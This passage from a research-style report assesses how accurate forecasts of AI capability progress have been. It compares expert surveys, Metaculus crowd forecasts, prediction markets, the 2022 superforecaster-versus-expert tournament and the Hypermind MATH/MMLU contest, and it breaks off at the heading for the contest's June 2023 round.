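The respondents may have erred because the survey misled them. Someone asked when AI will be able to do a task may assume that it can't yet, and look for a harder interpretation of the task. The team had kept the old tasks whether or not it thought AI had achieved them, so that the surveys would be comparable. Alexander answers this objection by pointing to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed. The judges ruled that ChatGPT met five milestones that no system had met while the survey was open.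 The respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years.

The ChatGPT comparison is good evidence, but it counts as only one surprise because a single product met all five milestones. The count of nine early and none late is weaker evidence than it looks. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no forecast could have turned out late by June 2023. The low probabilities that respondents gave to events that then happened are more convincing.

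Alexander's explanation is that many respondents, rather than working out a date, choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, and would choose the same number in any year. If they all did this, every date would move six years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The median shift was three years, halfway between that and the zero expected if they had all kept the same dates. The 2016 answers also cluster on a round number, with a median of exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks. If Alexander is right, the 2016 group did well partly because AI happened to reach the medium-hard tasks after about the number of years people tend to name.

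### Disputes over what counts as done

Alexander's case depends on whether AI had done these tasks, and their full wording is often stricter than his summaries. The factoid task requires AI to answer "any" easily Googleable question better than an expert with internet access. The game task requires a complete explanation of a machine's moves in any game that machines play well. A respondent could reasonably deny that ChatGPT met either standard in 2022.

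This defence of the 2022 respondents also changes the 2016 result. If ChatGPT had not met the three question-answering tasks or the game-explanation task by February 2023, the number of achievements in Levermore's table would fall from ten to six. The 2016 group expected nine, so they would look too optimistic. But their Brier score would improve from 0.21 to 0.14, because they had given three of those four tasks only a 10% chance.

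In other cases, Alexander's wording of the task differs from the survey's. He describes the laundry task as matching the best humans, but the survey's question specifies only the speed and quality of a median clothing-store employee. He shortens the StarCraft task to beating the best human players, while the survey's question requires AI to win at least half the time, given a video of the screen. A program that reads unit positions directly from the game's software could meet Alexander's description but not the survey's.

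The graders also disagree about results. Levermore marked the school essay as not yet achieved in February 2023, while Alexander dated its achievement to 2023. Alexander is also inconsistent about transcribing speech and making video from a new angle, marking each as achieved in one table but not in another.

The table below uses Alexander's achievement dates and his medians, which come from respondents who were asked to give years. Levermore had also marked every achieved task in the table as done, except the essay. "Too slow" means AI achieved the task before the forecast year.

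| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | Achieved, according to Alexander | Error in 2016 | Error in 2022 | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 | None | 8 years too slow | Yes: Pluribus did not win the tournament itself |
| Sort unfamiliar images into classes | 2020.5 | 2025 | 2021 | About none | 4 years too slow | No |
| Write simple Python code, such as quicksort | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 | 5 years too slow | 4 years too slow | Yes: the task allows only a specification and examples |
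| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 | 1 year too fast | 5 years too slow | No |
| Answer factoid questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026.5 | 2022 | 1 year too fast | 4.5 years too slow | Yes: "any" question |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 | 4 years too slow | 10 years too slow | Yes: "good" is a matter of judgement |
| Explain an AI's moves in a game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 | 4 years too slow | 9 years too slow | Yes: any game that machines play well |
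| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | None | 2 years too slow | Yes: Levermore disagrees |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by mid-2023 | At least 3 years too fast | Unsettled in mid-2023 | No |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021.5 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 | At least 1.5 years too fast | Unsettled in mid-2023 | No |

### Directional bias by survey year

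The 2016 forecasts show no clear overall bias on the 2023 gradings. They put several language and coding tasks too late, and games and robotics tasks too early. That balance may change with the 15 tasks that had a ten-year median, which came due in mid-2026. Levermore had already marked six of them as done in February 2023. If the medians were unbiased, about half of the 15 should have been achieved by mid-2026, so more than two further achievements by then would suggest that the forecasts for this group were too late. Three of the remaining nine tasks involve producing audio: reading text aloud like a voice actor, composing a song good enough for the US top 40, and imitating a particular musician. The others include assembling any Lego set and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot.

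Neither grader could test the most distant 2016 forecasts. Researchers had expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest in 2051 and to prove publishable theorems in 2066. By 2022 the median forecasts had moved to 2027 and 2037. If these newer dates are closer to the truth, the 2016 forecasts for these tasks were decades too late. Levermore's score barely reflects this error, because it was correct under either set of dates to give these milestones a low probability of happening by 2022.

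The 2022 forecasts were too slow. All eight achieved tasks in the table came before their median forecast dates, by almost six years on average. Some of these errors disappear if the wording is read strictly, but the image-sorting and list-sorting forecasts don't depend on the disputed wording and were four and five years too slow, respectively.

A year later, researchers corrected this only partly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 shared tasks and later for 11, with an average change of one year. That is small compared with the errors in the table, so the 2023 forecasts were probably still too slow on language tasks. The 2023 survey's newer questions are harder to grade. Respondents gave AI at least an even chance of building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and at least an even chance of fine-tuning a language model by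 then, both without human help. These forecasts could prove too slow before 2028, but they can't prove too fast until then.

It is too early to measure the December 2024 survey's bias on tasks whose median dates are several years away. Its HLMI date is five years earlier than the 2023 survey's, so researchers were still revising their forecasts in the direction that would correct the 2022 errors.

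## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets on AI questions

Unlike survey respondents, forecasters on a platform can revise their answers as news arrives, and traders can profit from doing so quickly. If revising helps, platforms and markets should be more accurate on AI questions than surveys are. Metaculus has a published record on AI questions, nearly all of it from 2023 or earlier. There is much less evidence on markets.

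### How a crowd forecast or a price forms

Metaculus's crowd forecast, called the Community Prediction, is the median of each person's latest forecast, with more weight given to recent ones. In one of Metaculus's examples, three people say 80%, 60% and 20%, so the crowd forecast is 60%. When the person who said 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. To keep stale forecasts out of the median, a forecast now lapses by default if the forecaster doesn't update it for 10% of the question's lifetime.

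Until November 2024 the site maintained a second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction. It gave more weight to people with better records and pushed the result towards 0% or 100% to correct for systematic biases. Some of the evidence below concerns this second forecast.

Markets turn opinions into a price in two main ways. One is an order book, which Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, uses. Suppose a trader offers 30 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if a company releases a model by June, and the lowest asking price is 34 cents. The buyer and seller trade only when one accepts the other's price. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% can keep buying at the lowest asking price until it approaches 50 cents or their money runs out. Polymarket runs on a blockchain and lets people trade under pseudonyms.

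On Manifold, where people bet play money and a formula sets the prices, a single confident person can move a small market a long way. In a simple version of the formula, a pool holds 100 "yes" shares and 100 "no" shares, and the price of "yes" is the number of "no" shares divided by the total, here 50%. Someone who bets 20 on "yes" adds 20 shares of each kind, then takes out enough "yes" shares to bring the product of the two share counts back to 10,000. That leaves 83 "yes" and 120 "no" shares, so the price rises to 59%. In a pool ten times as large, the same bet would raise the price only to 51%.

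### The 2021 study

In July 2021 an analyst graded 64 resolved AI questions from Metaculus, using the crowd forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, describes the result as weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd expected faster progress than occurred.

Most of that evidence came from 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a given date. The median forecasts implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, there would have been a 2.5% chance of a shortfall that large. But a slow year for AI affects many questions at once, so they weren't fully independent, and the result was less surprising than that figure suggests. Half of the yes-or-no questions also ran for 77 days or less, so this is a record of very short-range forecasting.

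Some of the shortfall had little to do with what AI could do, so forecasters could lose points even if they judged the technology correctly. Performance on some tasks didn't improve, apparently because nobody had tried to improve it. On another question, a system met the technical requirements, but its developers hadn't submitted the result to a journal, which the question also required.

The crowd's Brier score was 0.203, almost exactly what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect from the same probabilities, so it did not indicate a problem.

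The study also covered 16 numerical questions. Eight results showed faster or riskier progress than the crowd had predicted and eight showed the opposite, so there was no sign of directional bias. But the crowd's ranges were much too narrow. Only two results fell in the middle half of the crowd's range, compared with the eight or so expected from a calibrated crowd.

### The dispute over "near chance"

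In March 2023 another analyst noted that, according to Metaculus' track record page, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 on yes-or-no questions in the category "Artificial intelligence", compared with 0.126 across the whole site. Since answering 50% every time scores 0.25, the analyst concluded that the crowd was performing close to randomly on AI.

Metaculus (2023) replied in May with *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, objecting mainly that the 0.237 score came from a small subset of the site's AI questions. Metaculus pooled four of the site's overlapping AI categories, which gave 152 resolved questions, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 numerical. On the yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.207, about 17% better than answering 50% every time, and the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182.

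The evidence for Metaculus was stronger on the numerical questions. The crowd's continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better, was 0.096, which is 44% better than the 0.172 it would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. When the staff resampled the questions to see how much luck could matter, the crowd did as badly as the even spread less than 0.1% of the time. Peter Mühlbacher, who co-wrote the reply, commented that the crowd had been overconfident on the numerical questions where it did worst. The 2021 study had also found overconfidence.

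Both sides graded forecasts over the whole life of each question, so the scores include the final days, when the answer is often nearly obvious. They also compared the crowd mainly with a forecast of 50%, which is a weak test. In the disputed category, about 36.5% of the yes-or-no questions had resolved "yes". Answering 36.5% every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd, but nobody could have known that percentage beforehand. A fairer baseline is to forecast, for each new question, the share of related questions that had already resolved "yes". This scored 0.248 on 56 AI questions, clearly worse than the crowd's pooled score.

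The crowd's advantage shrank as lead time grew. These scores come from the track record page as of spring 2023, and the AI columns cover only the disputed category.

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community Prediction, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI | Community Prediction, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
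| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |

Each row covers fewer questions than the one above because many weren't open for a full year, so part of the change may come from which questions remain. Thirteen questions are also far too few for a precise estimate. But on this evidence, the displayed crowd forecast six months or more ahead was hardly more informative than a forecast of 50% on every question.

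Metaculus was right that its AI record as a whole is better than chance, and "near chance" was a fair description of the crowd's median on one category of yes-or-no questions. The analyst who described it that way had also noted that the Metaculus Prediction, which weights people by their past accuracy, did considerably better on those questions. The weighting seems to have helped a lot on them, although it made the numerical forecasts slightly worse (0.103 against 0.096).

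Neither figure measures skill at predicting AI capabilities specifically. The four categories also include questions about AI laws, export bans, company strategy and funding.

### The AI Progress Tournament

Prieto's study comes closer to measuring that skill. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for accurate forecasters. The questions had time horizons ranging from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. Prieto graded the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed to new forecasts, and noted that nobody else had thoroughly checked his results.

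Metaculus's forecasts had an average log score of 0.701, on a scale where higher is better and a uniform guess over the allowed range scores zero. About 70% of the forecasts beat the uniform guess, and a quarter scored −0.165 or worse.

The average score across all resolved numerical questions on the site was 2.17. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical tournament forecast put about twice as much probability density on the actual result as a uniform guess would have, compared with almost nine times as much for the site as a whole. Prieto suggests that the tournament questions may have been harder or that forecasters may have taken less care over them.

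The ranges that question writers chose could also explain some of the gap. Suppose someone predicts that a test score will fall between 60 and 80, with every value equally likely, and the result is 70. If the question allowed answers from 0 to 100, the forecast gets a log score of 1.61. If it allowed only 50 to 90, the same forecast gets 0.69. A writer who already knows roughly where the answer will fall can set a narrower range, which leaves forecasters less room to beat a uniform guess.

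Metaculus had put an earlier set of AI questions to a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts in late 2019 and early 2020. Their average log score on the 11 numerical questions that resolved was 1.766, much closer to the site's average. Eleven questions are too few to show whether the forecasters or the questions explain the difference, but AI questions don't always produce scores as low as the tournament's.

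#### Benchmarks too low, compute and papers too high

Prieto checked for directional bias by looking at where each result fell within the forecast's range. For example, if Metaculus gave a 90% chance that AI would score lower than it did, the result was at the 90th percentile, and progress was faster than expected. If the forecasts were unbiased, the results should be spread evenly across the percentiles.

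Over all 69 questions, the results were spread evenly enough that a statistical test found no bias. Once Prieto separated the questions by subject, the errors ran in opposite directions:

- **Benchmarks:** Metaculus underestimated the best scores that AI systems would achieve.
- **Compute:** it overestimated growth, for example in how much computation a dollar's worth of the best graphics chips could do.
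- **Papers:** it overestimated how many preprints researchers would post in particular areas of machine learning.
- **Economic indicators:** it slightly overestimated figures such as the market value of technology companies, but by so little that chance could explain it.

The difference between benchmarks and the other subjects was statistically significant, though less securely for the economic questions.

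Prieto considers the possibility that AI advances quickly on well-defined tests while investment, attention and practical effects lag behind, but doubts that the questions can support this conclusion. Some of the compute questions tracked the TOP500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Those machines mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest contained no graphics chips. An overestimate of their total power is therefore weak evidence about the computing power that companies use to train AI. And the number of preprints over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field.

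The benchmark result is harder to dismiss because the questions measured what AI systems could do. It also matches the error in the 2022 researcher survey. But most of the tournament questions resolved before or very soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, so they don't show whether forecasters later corrected the mistake.

The largest misses were on compute, economic indicators, and text and image benchmarks. Prieto found no common cause and didn't think they were near misses in which a surprising paper came out just before the deadline. When Metaculus was too optimistic, it tended to be badly wrong, with the result more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of the forecast than between the 10th and the 50th.

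#### Lead time and crowd size

Forecasts made further ahead did not score detectably worse. Prieto compared each score with the time between the question's closing and its resolution, and estimated an effect between −0.002 and 0.002 per unit of time. If the unit is a day, that interval allows the score to fall by as much as 0.73 a year, more than the average score, so the study can't rule out a large effect of lead time.

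Larger crowds didn't do better either. Every question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and Prieto suspects that adding people to a crowd of that size improves its forecasts very little. This result is no reason to trust a forecast from five people as much as one from 50.

### Evidence since 2023

No later score for Metaculus' AI questions alone seems to be available. In spring 2026, ten Metaculus Pro forecasters, whom the site selects for their strong records, answered 99 questions as a human benchmark for forecasting bots and outperformed the bots. But the questions covered elections, health and sports as well as AI, so the overall result doesn't show how well either group did on the AI questions.

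There is even less evidence on prediction markets. No known study scores Manifold, Polymarket or Kalshi prices on model releases, leaderboard ranks or benchmark scores, although the data for one exist. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. It sorted Kalshi's contracts into sports, politics, cryptocurrency, finance, weather and entertainment, with no category for AI. On Polymarket, 42.5% of the markets fell under "other", which includes technology launches, and the paper did not analyse that group separately.

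Research on election markets suggests that AI markets with few traders may be less accurate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared daily forecasts of the 2024 US elections. Kalshi and Polymarket both beat every poll-based model on the national presidential race. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and attracted little trading, were less accurate.

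*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that most of the improvement in a market's accuracy came with the first 1,000 units of trading, and that trading beyond 10,000 brought no further improvement. Time mattered more than trading volume. A few days after a year-long market opened, its price carried essentially no information beyond how often such markets resolve "yes". A newly opened market on next year's best AI model may therefore deserve very little weight, even if people trade in it heavily.

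*Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* compares a forecasting platform and a prediction market on 64 yes-or-no questions that both carried. It reports average Brier scores of 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold. The questions weren't a random sample and weren't specifically about AI, so the scores can't show which site forecasts AI better.

### Does general accuracy carry over to AI?

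Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* presents the site's question on when AGI will arrive as a valuable resource, but supports the site's forecasts with their record on other subjects. In a large annual prediction contest, the Community Prediction did better than 99.5% of participants in 2023 and 97.7% in 2024. It also forecast the 2022 US midterm elections better than real-money markets did, and it beat experts at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Events that the site's crowd calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

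These are good reasons to take Metaculus seriously, but its AI results were much worse than its general ones. Its Brier score on yes-or-no AI questions was 0.207, compared with a site average of about 0.127, and the tournament's log score was less than a third of the average for numerical questions. Harder questions could account for much of this, and the crowd may still have been the best forecaster available. But the reason for the larger errors matters little to someone deciding how far to rely on a particular AI forecast. Metaculus staff wrote in 2023 that a good record across AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any specific one.

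Market prices also vary in reliability by subject. Kalshi was well calibrated on average, but Le found that when a contract there traded at 75 cents, the event happened about 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time in weather. He attributes roughly half of the raw variation he measured to statistical noise, but political prices were too close to 50% on both exchanges. Without a comparable study of AI contracts, nobody knows whether their prices need adjusting, or in which direction.

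A crowd's forecast is usually more accurate than those of most of its members, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI questions. The Community Prediction on an AI question is therefore probably more accurate than a randomly chosen forecaster from the same page. But averaging can't cancel an error that most of the crowd shares, and the tournament forecasters' errors on benchmarks were mostly underestimates of progress.

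## Superforecasters and domain experts in the 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered the same questions. This allows a more direct comparison of specialists and skilled generalists than the record of a platform such as Metaculus, where users choose which questions to answer. The institute graded the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters by considerably more.

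### How the tournament worked

The organisers mainly wanted estimates of long-term risks to humanity. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that he and Tetlock had found no systematic survey of such estimates. Earlier sources also defined the risks so differently that their numbers were hard to compare. The team therefore spent about six months writing precise definitions, and the one for an AI-caused catastrophe was three pages long.

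Each participant first forecast alone. According to Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, superforecasters then joined online groups with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the participants debated again and resubmitted their forecasts. They made their last changes by 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

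According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, teams competed for cash prizes that rewarded accuracy, and the organisers also wanted to reward written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Accuracy prizes don't work for questions about 2100 because the outcome comes too late, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what other forecasters will say. This gives participants a reason to take distant questions seriously, but it may also tempt someone with an unusual opinion to move towards the expected consensus. The institute's grading of the 38 resolved questions doesn't depend on reciprocal scoring, because the institute can compare those forecasts with outcomes.

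The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring the two groups to similar answers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. This makes the groups easier to compare, since similar forecasts would give little evidence of which group was better. The discussion also gave the superforecasters a chance to hear the experts' arguments about AI before giving their final answers.

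Clancy counts 59 questions in the tournament, while the institute counts 172, probably because it treats a question with several target dates as several questions. If so, some of the 38 resolved questions may differ only in their target dates, and the set would provide less independent evidence than 38 questions on separate topics.

### The forecasts of AI progress

Participants forecast the best scores AI systems would reach on three benchmarks: MATH (problems from mathematics contests), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). They also forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-level performance in July 2025, about two years and nine months after the tournament ended.

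The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

On all four questions, the superforecasters gave the actual outcome less than half the probability that the experts did. (The tournament's forecasts for mid-2023 are a separate test, which Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) scores, and participants also forecast the cost of the most expensive training run.)

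The three benchmark percentages are harder to interpret than they look. On questions about quantities, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles rather than a probability for each possible score. To turn these into a probability for the actual result, a checker has to draw a curve through the five points and decide which range of scores counts as matching the result.

The probability a forecast gives to a result depends on the range of scores counted as matching it. Suppose a forecaster's 75th percentile for a benchmark is 70, their 95th is 85, and the result is 80. Spreading the probability evenly between those two percentiles gives 13% to a score from 75 to 85, 5% to a score from 78 to 82, and 12% to a score of 80 or higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives the probabilities but not the ranges behind them, so the experts' 21.4% on MATH could be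 a poor forecast of a wide range or a fairly good forecast of a narrow one. The institute does report that all three scores were significantly higher than participants had anticipated. The ratios in the last column are a fair comparison as long as the institute used the same range for both groups.

The Olympiad question is easier to interpret because an AI system either reaches gold by 2025 or doesn't. Both groups did poorly on it, though the experts did less badly. Scored as a yes-or-no question, it gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Their log scores are −3.8 and −2.5, respectively.

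The 2.3% may not be precise. If participants gave percentiles for the year of the gold medal, the lowest probability they were asked about was 5%, so the 2.3% depends on the curve that the institute drew. Karger also says that most research on forecasting comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%, and he doesn't think anyone knows how best to elicit much smaller probabilities. A superforecaster who wrote 2% may not have distinguished it carefully from 5%, though the two get very different log scores.

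### Why the groups tied overall

Across all 38 questions, the most accurate group of participants scored 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the gap between a forecaster at the 50th percentile and one at the 57th.

Forecasts about climate technology help explain why the experts were more accurate on AI benchmarks but only tied with the superforecasters overall. Both groups expected climate technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts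 0.60 million.

The experts therefore expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields. AI moved faster than either group expected and climate technology moved more slowly, so the experts' optimism made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI experts may have known more about AI than the superforecasters did, but people who simply expect rapid progress in their own field would have produced the same results.

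Only four of the 38 questions were about AI. If each question counts equally, and the superforecasters trailed the experts by a full standard deviation on those four but matched them on the other 34, they would trail by only 0.11 standard deviations overall, which is less than the gap the institute found to be insignificant. The overall tie could therefore mislead someone deciding whom to trust on AI, because it could hide a large difference between the groups on those four questions.

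With 38 questions, many about events that nearly everyone thought unlikely, the comparison could easily miss a real difference in skill. A result that isn't statistically significant therefore doesn't establish that the groups are equally good.

### Who the domain experts were

According to Clancy, the experts typically worked on the tournament's subjects in academic departments, research laboratories or think tanks. Their fields included AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so only some of the 89 were AI specialists.

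For the overall comparison, the institute counted experts only on questions in their own field, such as AI specialists on AI questions and climate specialists on climate questions. This is a sensible way to test whether expertise helps, but it means that the "domain experts" who tied with the superforecasters were different people for each subject.

The term "domain experts" is sometimes used more broadly. When Karger gives the domain experts' estimate of total human extinction risk in the interview, he means the average across all the experts in the project. The AI figures in the table probably come from AI specialists only, since the institute's accuracy comparison uses the narrower sense. If so, they represent only some of the 89 experts. The group for a single subject could be small. Karger says the tournament had only about ten nuclear experts, for example, and replacing three or four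 people in a group that size could noticeably change its forecast.

If the figures instead cover all the experts, they include forecasts from people who study pandemics and nuclear weapons. The experts' lead over the superforecasters would then be harder to attribute to knowledge of AI.

The tournament's AI experts were volunteers, not a representative sample of AI researchers. People who worry about AI may be more likely both to volunteer for a four-month tournament about threats to humanity and to expect fast AI progress. The AI Impacts surveys instead drew on people who had published at machine-learning conferences. Respondents to its 2022 survey, who answered the same summer, also expected most of the milestones that have been checked to arrive later than they did. The experts' advantage in the tournament is therefore weak evidence that machine-learning researchers in general would have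 beaten the superforecasters.

### The public, the median and simple rules

The institute also put questions to a sample of educated members of the public. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would place them at about the 3rd percentile. That gap is ten times the one between the tournament's best and worst groups. Some of it may reflect effort as well as skill, because the tournament's participants had months to research, argue and revise. But it suggests that choosing between a superforecaster and an expert matters far less than choosing either of them over someone without special knowledge or practice.

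Using the median forecast of a panel of experts instead of one expert's forecast also improved accuracy. The gain was about one standard deviation, which is like moving from the middle of the field to the 84th percentile, and was more than five times the gap between the least and most accurate groups.

The participants did worse against mechanical rules. Individual forecasters failed to beat either a forecast of no change or trend extrapolation. The median forecast did better, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast and none that it beat trend extrapolation.

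The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the kinds of questions that resolved. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. When such an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 3% chance gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0009, but a rule that gave it no chance gets exactly 0. With enough such questions, a mechanical rule can outscore people who made no serious mistakes.

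The AI benchmark questions were different because scores changed quickly. If participants predicted that scores would rise, and scores rose even more, then "no change" missed by more than the participants did. On the Olympiad question, a rule that gave a gold medal zero probability would have received a log score of minus infinity. So the overall result is no reason to prefer "no change" when forecasting AI. Trend extrapolation could have done much better on the benchmarks, but the institute's summary doesn't report its results on AI questions alone.

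### Two explanations for the superforecasters' errors

One explanation is that superforecasters rely too much on base rates, or how often similar events have happened before. Someone estimating the chance of an Olympiad gold medal within three years might ask how often AI has reached a famous, difficult goal that quickly, and arrive at a low number. This method usually works well, especially on the geopolitical questions where superforecasters mainly earned their reputation, because those often have a long history of comparable cases and the situation frequently stays as it is. But when a technology improves quickly, past frequencies come mostly from years of slower progress, so a forecaster who relies on them will expect milestones later than they occur.

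The results partly fit this account. The superforecasters gave all four AI outcomes lower probabilities than the experts did, and they also expected less progress in climate technology. The same caution would have made their forecasts less accurate in a field where progress sped up and more accurate in one where it didn't.

The carbon-capture forecast is hard to reconcile with the idea that superforecasters leaned heavily on the past. A forecaster who did so would have predicted that the machines would keep capturing very little, and would have been nearly right. The superforecasters' median was 32 times too high. They were more cautious than the experts, but they still forecast rapid change in a technology that had barely begun to operate, so a general refusal to expect progress doesn't explain why they underestimated AI.

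The superforecasters may have known less about AI, or spent less time on it, since they also had to answer questions about weapons, energy and disease. Discussing AI with experts should have reduced any gap in knowledge, but perhaps not by much if few members of a merged group were AI specialists.

Another explanation is that four related surprises are very little evidence of anyone's skill. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models, and the models that improved on one generally improved on the others. Better mathematical reasoning also brought AI closer to an Olympiad gold medal. A forecaster who underestimated the pace of these improvements would probably miss all four outcomes, so the misses may reflect a single mistake.

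If the four outcomes were independent, the experts' forecasts would have given the full set of results a probability about 65 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts did (calculated from the table as 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, before rounding). That would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. If the four outcomes were really one event, the results would favour the experts by a factor of only two to four. An advantage that small could easily come from luck, or from a tendency to expect fast progress that happened to suit these years.

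The truth is probably between those extremes and nearer the lower one. The Olympiad result adds some evidence to the others, because a contest for gifted mathematicians and a reading test measure different abilities. But the four results share too many causes to count as separate tests. The institute's summary also gives the groups' probabilities for only these four outcomes. The resolved questions included other indicators of AI progress, and the superforecasters may have been more accurate than the experts on some of them.

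More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. The superforecasters also gave the lower probability on the Olympiad question. Both disagreements are largely about how fast AI will improve, so the answer will not be an independent test of the base-rate explanation. Fast-moving trends outside AI would be a better test, because superforecasters who rely too heavily on the past should underestimate those too.

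## Four groups on the same two benchmarks, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. After the first results came in, he published his own forecasts for the following year, and the Metaculus crowd answered the same questions. He later compared all of these with the forecasts that the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters had made for the same benchmarks.

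### The contest

In *Language models surprised us* (2023), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, grantmaker Ajeya Cotra describes how hard both benchmarks were at the time. MATH consists of contest problems for strong American high-school students, and a system has to produce each answer instead of picking from a list. Computer science students got 40% to 90% of the problems right, while the best model in early 2021 got about 7%. MATH's creators found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms. On MMLU, most models other than GPT-3 scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

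Steinhardt's research group launched the contest in August 2021 with money from Open Philanthropy. Participants forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool, which Steinhardt estimated at about $80 per participant, or $20 for each of the four dates. He and Cotra call the participants superforecasters, but he later said that they hadn't seemed especially good at AI questions, or hadn't tried hard enough.

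Participants entered a range of scores with probabilities attached. Hypermind's website limited how wide some ranges could be, so very unsure participants could not always express their full uncertainty.

### The first round: June 2022

| Benchmark | Predicted | Result | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Video recognition (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
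| Recognising images altered to fool the system (CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

According to Cotra, the forecasters had considered a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress. In 2021 their prediction of 52% by 2025 had astonished him, and he wasn't sure even the top of his own range would have included 50%. AI nearly reached 52% within a year. He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse still, but they had registered no forecasts he could check.

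The error on MATH was so large partly because of unlucky timing. Google published its Minerva model's 50.3% result on the last day that counted. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the same forecasters' prediction for June 2023 would still have been too low, at just 21%.

Low pay and a restrictive website can't explain the whole error either. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The group used software that allowed a range of any width, but it still gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would exceed 50.3%, which Minerva reached in 2022.

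Eli Lifland, a Samotsvety member who also took part in the Hypermind contest, estimated how much the limit on ranges had hurt his forecasts. He thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have contained the MMLU result without the limit. For MATH, he was 90% sure the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

### The second round: June 2023

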